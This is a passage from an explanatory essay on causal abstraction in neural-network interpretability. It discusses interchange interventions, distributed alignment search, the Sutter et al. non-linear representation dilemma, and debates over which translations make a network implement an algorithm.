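Interchange intervention accuracy is an average. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the worst case instead. For each allowed intervention and context, they measure the distance between the two outcomes that an exact abstraction requires to be equal. The error is the largest of these distances. If a wrong output counts as a distance of 1, the raw neurons of the "and" network have the largest possible error.

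In a probabilistic version, Beckers and colleagues average over contexts and over the different ways to carry out a high-level intervention. For example, one could bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is unlikely to do that. They still take the maximum over the high-level interventions.

Geiger and colleagues let the user choose the measure of similarity, the probability for each intervention and the statistic that summarises the results. They note that safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some kinds of input and not for others. An average over all inputs could hide a failure on the few inputs where perfect faithfulness is needed.

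### Learning the rotation

In the "and" network we know the angle of rotation, but in a trained network we have to find it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search to do this, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The experimenter chooses a layer and how many coordinates to assign to each high-level variable. Gradient descent then adjusts a rotation of that layer so that swapping the assigned coordinates changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout.

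Their main test was a three-layer network that they had trained on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random vector, and the network answered perfectly even on vectors it had not met in training. They compared the learned rotation with two ways of using whole neurons: a brute-force search through blocks of neighbouring neurons, and the assignment of neurons closest to the learned rotation. They also tried three hypotheses about what the network computes along the way, all of which fit its outputs perfectly. These are the best accuracies for its first layer, where 0.50 is roughly chance:

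| Proposed intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Brute-force search | Closest assignment of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

None of the groupings of neurons they tried came close to matching the standard algorithm, but they found it after applying a rotation. The method didn't make every hypothesis fit, since they found no rotation that gave a variable for the identity of the first object. They also searched inside the coordinates for "the first pair matches" and didn't find that identity there either (scores of 0.50 to 0.51). The network therefore seems to store the relation itself and not just the objects. However, the scores are the best of three runs and come from the data used to learn the rotation.

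The same check gave a different answer for BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and about half the examples contained a negation that reversed the answer. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for negation. The learned rotation scored 1.00 in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. But the coordinates for entailment split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98. What had looked like a relation between two words was just a record of the two words. A perfect score can therefore leave open what a variable represents. (The paper's comparison with brute-force search is doubtful here, because it prints the same nine brute-force scores as for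 the equality network, which looks like a copying error.)

As a further control, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the equality task. The search failed in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took the results as a sign that the method can't create new behaviour out of random structure. The rise in accuracy also shows that, with enough neurons to search, even a rotation can find a match in a network that has learned nothing.

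*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapted the method for larger models, including the language model Alpaca. The new version, Boundless DAS, learns how many coordinates each variable needs, so the experimenter no longer has to try different numbers by hand.

A more recent benchmark supports tests based on interventions but reveals a weakness in this one. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten simulated systems with agreed explanations and broke either the system or the explanation. They then checked whether more than thirty measures could tell valid explanations from invalid ones. Only causal measures did so reliably, and only if they also intervened on the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out.

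Méloux and colleagues add that even perfect interchange intervention accuracy doesn't establish a causal abstraction, because it compares only outputs and the intermediate variables may still disagree. Their own measure passed every test in the benchmark, though they designed both the measure and the benchmark. They also require interventions on omitted variables. This requirement seems to count against the equality circuit as a description of the small hand-built network, because holding one neuron in the omitted second row at 5 changes the network's answer. None of the ten systems in the benchmark is a language model, so the benchmark doesn't show how often these problems arise in language models.

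### A common language for other methods

The theory's 2023 preprint, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, presented five existing kinds of explanation as special cases of causal abstraction. By 2025, Geiger and colleagues had extended this claim to most of the main techniques of mechanistic interpretability.

Causal mediation analysis is easy to express in terms of causal abstraction. It measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through some internal part Z. The total effect of changing the input from x to x′ is the resulting change in the output. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the input stays at x but Z is set to the value it would have on x′. Setting Z this way is an interchange intervention with base x and source x′. If the two effects are always equal, the whole effect passes through Z, which in causal abstraction means that the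 high-level model made of input, Z and output has no direct arrow from input to output.

For example, the small equality network outputs 0.01 on both x = 0, 0, 0, 1 and x′ = 0, 1, 0, 0, so the total effect of changing x to x′ is zero. But with x as the input, holding H1 and H2 at their values on x′ lowers the output to 0, an indirect effect of −0.01. Because the two effects differ, H1 and H2 are not a complete mediator, although all four neurons in their row together are.

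An ablation disables part of a network, for instance by setting it to zero or its average value, to see what goes wrong. The high-level model of an ablation has an input, an output and a switch that is 0 normally and 1 during the ablation. Its output is whatever the network would normally produce when the switch is 0, and the damaged behaviour that the researcher predicts when it is 1. The model is an exact transformation of the network if the ablation causes exactly that damage. It has no variable for the values of the concept that the researcher hopes to remove, so, as Geiger and colleagues point out, an ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

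Other translations are less exact. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activity as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. It counts as a translation only if it reconstructs the activity perfectly, and in practice none does. Steering a model by adding a fixed vector to its activity also fits the framework. But the vector may push the network into states that no input produces, so Geiger and colleagues warn that successful steering may not reveal how the network reasons. The framework describes these methods in a common language, which makes it easier to state differences in how informative they are.

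Nor do tests built on similar ideas always agree. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compared three of them and found that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects:

- Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs. If the network and the algorithm both always give the same constant output, the algorithm can contain any invented circuit and still score 100%.
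- Causal scrubbing, from the non-profit Redwood Research, swaps only values that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable, and checks that the network still performs as before. A "hypothesis" in which every step stores all its inputs allows no swaps, so it always passes.
- Jenner's own test checks each step separately. If a network runs two copies of a circuit and averages them, the test will often accept a description that mentions only one.

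A full causal abstraction passes both the output test and Jenner's, but Jenner and colleagues doubt that any other such guarantee holds. Causal scrubbing can be stricter in one respect, because it makes separate copies of shared parts of the network and so can mix values from more inputs at once. Jenner was not convinced that the strictest test is always best. If two copies of a circuit agree on every input the network will receive, it isn't obvious that an explanation of the network's behaviour has to include both.

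## Does the theory let every network implement every algorithm?

If there is no limit on the translations, a network that meets a few conditions implements every algorithm that gives the same outputs and is small enough to fit inside it. Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before anyone raised it about neural networks.

In 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system runs a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states so that the steps match. Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) argued that such theories make running a computation trivial. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states, and a program passes through the states P, Q, P and R. If we map the rock's first and third states to P, its second to Q and its fourth to R, then by this theory the rock has run the program. The same method works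 for any other program that passes through four states.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 with stricter conditions for implementing a computation. The computation's state must have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations among those parts must match the computation's rules. The rock fails because the labels cover only the states it actually went through, while the program's rules also cover what would have happened from other states.

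Geiger, Harding and Icard turn this causal matching into a definition. A system implements a computation if the computation is an abstraction-under-translation of the system, using a translation from some permitted class. The definition relates two causal models, so a claim about a brain has to start with a causal model of the brain. The definition leaves open which translations to permit, and almost everything in dispute depends on this choice. The class might contain only linear maps, such as rotations, or every one-to-one map.

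### A circuit with a missing comparison

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an awkward case themselves. In their second circuit, gate D1 tests whether the first pair matches, like B1 in the equality circuit. But the other gate, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2, so D1 affects nothing. The equality circuit's B2 compares just the last two objects, and no gate in the second circuit does that.

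Yet this circuit translates into the equality circuit. Let B1 be D1, let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise, and keep the inputs and the output as they are. B2 then equals the second pair's result, because D1 is the first pair's result and D2 records whether the two results match. The translation loses no information, since B1 and B2 together determine D2.

The trouble starts with interventions. To imitate setting B1 to 0, we have to hold D1 at 0 and also give D2 a new mechanism, which makes it 1 if A3 and A4 differ. (The recipe printed in the paper holds D1 at 1 and makes D2 test whether A3 and A4 match. By the paper's own map, that sets B1 to 1.) On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the results are:

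| Circuit | Operation | First gate | Second gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | none | B1 = 1 | B2 = 0 | 0 |
| Equality | hold B1 at 0 | B1 = 0 | B2 = 0 | 1 |
| Second | none | D1 = 1 | D2 = 0 | 0 |
| Second | hold D1 at 0 | D1 = 0 | D2 = 0 | 0 |
| Second | hold D1 at 0 and rewrite D2 | D1 = 0 | D2 = 1 | 1 |

The second circuit has no causal link from its first gate to its output, so the experimenter has to supply one by rewriting D2. The definition allows this because these operations combine in the same way as hard interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that one might feel strongly the second circuit doesn't run the equality algorithm. Allowing only linear maps would exclude this translation, since no linear formula in D1 and D2 tests whether they are equal.

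### A proof that the problem is general

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much broader result. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state (the values of all the neurons in a layer) at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
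- The network has room for the algorithm: one neuron for each variable, in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task, so its outputs agree with the algorithm's.

Under these assumptions, some translation makes the algorithm match the network under every interchange intervention, including those that copy values from runs that themselves included interchange interventions. The last assumption limits "every algorithm" to those that compute the same function as the network. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the networks behind most language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding.

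A layer with two neurons shows how the proof works. If the inputs are numbered, the translation redescribes the hidden state for input 5 as (5, 5), the state for input 9 as (9, 9), and so on. Each coordinate identifies the input, so the first coordinate alone determines the value of whatever variable the algorithm has at that point.

If we now run the network on input 5 and swap in the first coordinate from input 9, we get (9, 5). This never occurs in an ordinary run, so we can pair it with any unused hidden state. We choose one that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts for this swap. Unused states never run out, because the swaps can be listed, while the hidden states that lead to a given output fill a continuous region and cannot be listed.

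Whoever builds this translation must therefore work out the algorithm's output for every swap beforehand. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the construction as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a translation from limited data.

### Can anyone find these maps?

To find out, Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with increasingly powerful maps. They compared raw neurons, linear maps like the original rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can bend a layer's space as well as rotate it.

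Their language task uses sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. But with reversible networks as maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% at every size for untrained models with random weights.

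In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer reversible network reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of the model's training, although the model began to solve the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, and no such model can match the algorithm on every swap. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, so the model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. Tests on pairs of different sentences never check this. The 100% scores are therefore a warning about the test as researchers normally run it, and don't show that an untrained model exactly implements the algorithm.

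Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps "strikingly difficult" to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of only one of the algorithms tested on the equality network, the one that begins by copying the first object. For that algorithm, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The reversible network never exceeded 55% on its own training examples when there were 1.28 million of them, but it scored over 99% when there were only 1,000. Sutter and colleagues concluded that the map probably lacked the capacity to fit the larger set. For the two algorithms that test whether pairs match, reversible networks were close to perfect in all three layers, and they exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

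Another sign of difficulty was that the search found no good match in one of five separately trained copies of the 410-million-parameter model, even though that copy had learned the task. But the maps could be learned often enough that the difficulty of learning them is a weak defence.

A further experiment by Sutter and colleagues offers a better one. In the main language tests, the same names could appear in both training and test sentences. When the two sets shared no names, the search failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the fully trained model, the reversible network still gave perfect accuracy and the linear map did reasonably well. The main text reports only the failure to generalise and leaves the success on the trained model to an appendix. The full result is more favourable to causal abstraction, because the test with new names distinguished a model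 that had learned the task from one that had not.

Sutter and colleagues nonetheless see a dilemma. If researchers permit only linear maps, they assume in advance how networks store information, which is one of the things they hope to discover, but if they permit any map, they have no principled way to weigh its accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had a similar dispute, which they never settled, about probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's hidden states. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to permit.

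For language models, allowing only linear maps may exclude little. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. The lack of known examples is a reason to try linear maps first, but it doesn't explain why non-linear maps should be ruled out.

### Implementation without much explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's consequence. They consider allowing only "natural" parts of a system, or requiring an independent account of what its internal states represent. Neither restriction follows from interventionism, because even a contrived translation supports control and lets an experimenter change one high-level variable without changing the others. They therefore keep a minimal notion of implementation and look for the further constraint in an account of good explanation. They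 say that a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining much.

Researchers almost never want to explain just one fully specified behaviour of one system at one time. If they did, it would be hard to imagine what more to demand of an explanation. But they see only a small sample of behaviour, want to know what further training will do, and often have only a vague idea of what belongs to the task. Suppose a child passes the equality test with shapes and faces, and we say that the child uses the equality algorithm. If the child can tell up from down, we should expect the child to succeed when the second pair consists of arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that an algorithm can support such predictions only if its variables are "native to how the system works". Otherwise there is little reason to expect a new input to produce the right internal value.

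Their main evidence is *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which Icard co-wrote. Huang and colleagues tried to predict when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after they changed a task's inputs or wording. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two bounds. Changing the currency format, which doesn't affect the comparison, lowered its accuracy from 96% to 91%.

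Huang and colleagues' best method starts from an algorithm that researchers have already matched to the model. It takes the value of an internal variable from the run on a new input and inserts it into runs on inputs the model is known to get right. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the method rates the answer to the new input as probably correct. Huang and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the altered currencies, this method scored 0.86, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.63. Across five tasks, each altered in two ways, the method came first in eight of the ten tests and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

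These results support the claim that causal variables can help predict behaviour on new inputs. They don't show that contrived variables predict worse, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps. However, some variables in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but were poor predictors, which fits the distinction between implementing and explaining. They were probably poor predictors because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

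The reply mostly shifts the objection to the question of which translations to allow, rather than answering it. Geiger and Icard set out to separate faithful descriptions of a network from "just-so" stories. If every translation is allowed, a just-so story with the right outputs counts as faithful, so the theory needs a restriction on translations to tell the two apart. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe what that restriction should achieve, but they don't yet say what it is, and they expect it to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task.

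Prediction on new inputs also can't distinguish algorithms that agree on every input, as the equality circuit and the second circuit do. Once the arrows are coded as values of A3 and A4, both circuits pass the child's new test. Further learning might distinguish them. Changing what counts as a match in the second pair would mean changing one gate in the equality circuit, but the second circuit has no gate for that comparison alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard include further learning among the things an explanation should predict, but Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

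### When does a variable represent something?

The choice of translations also affects what we can say a network represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard use criteria from earlier work by Harding, under which an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

In the equality circuit, B2 meets all three. Its value tracks whether the last two objects match, and the output depends on it. If the two objects match but someone sets B2 to 0, B2 wrongly indicates that they differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that when a network implements the circuit, the neurons matched to B2 inherit this content and also represent whether the objects match.

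The second circuit is a hard case for this idea. D1 carries the information that the first two objects match, but the circuit never uses D1. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond that the representation lies in an operation on the circuit. When the first two objects match, the operation that corresponds to setting B1 to 1 leaves the circuit's behaviour unchanged, so in a sense the circuit already represents them as the same. This is consistent but far from the ordinary idea of a representation as something inside the system. If any translation is allowed and causal role is enough for content, a network also represents everything that has a variable in any algorithm that fits it.

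Misrepresentation raises a separate difficulty. Suppose a network follows the equality circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. A modified circuit with this mistake built in describes the network exactly, and under that description the network makes no error. Exact implementation alone therefore can't justify saying that the network misrepresents the pair. We also need a reason to prefer the original circuit, which is simpler but less accurate. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two possible reasons: a larger system might treat the answer as a mistake and correct it, or simpler algorithms might predict better in general.

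### Too many explanations for the same behaviour

An abstraction can misidentify a cause even when the translation is simple. Contributors to an online forum have debated a network that copies its first input, X1, to an internal variable X3 and then to its output. The second input, X2, has no effect, but X1 and X2 are equal in every input under consideration. One could propose an algorithm in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines the output, with Y1 matched to X2 and Y2 to X3. The algorithm and the network agree on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), even under interventions on the middle variable. On (1, 0), however, the network outputs 1 and the algorithm outputs 0.

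One response is that any explanation based on a limited set of inputs runs this risk and should therefore state its conditions, here that X1 equals X2. The puzzle's author objected that, even with this condition, the explanation predicts correctly but still describes the wrong mechanism.

How much this counts against Geiger and Icard's definition depends on whether the inputs are treated as separate variables. If X1 and X2 are separate, setting X2 to 1 while X1 stays at 0 is a legitimate test that exposes the mistake. If they form a single variable whose only values are (0, 0) and (1, 1), then matching Y1 to X1 and matching it to X2 are the same map, and nothing in the definition determines which input is causally responsible. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the practical version of this worry. A search may find a variable that exists only on the inputs used to find it, and more powerful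 search tools make this more likely.

Restricting the translations doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used no rotations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and enumerated possible explanations. They found 85 subnetworks that performed the task perfectly by themselves, and an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each one's neurons as logic gates. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

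These totals overstate the number of rival algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A stricter test that also covered the neurons an explanation leaves out might remove many of the matches. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the second rose from 8 to 3,700.

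Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. If an explanation only has to support prediction and control, several can be acceptable at once, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but predict the same results. Geiger, Harding and Icard could say the same. One of Méloux and colleagues' experiments also gives some support to their emphasis on a wide range of behaviour. When networks of a fixed size were trained to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but didn't change significantly beyond that.
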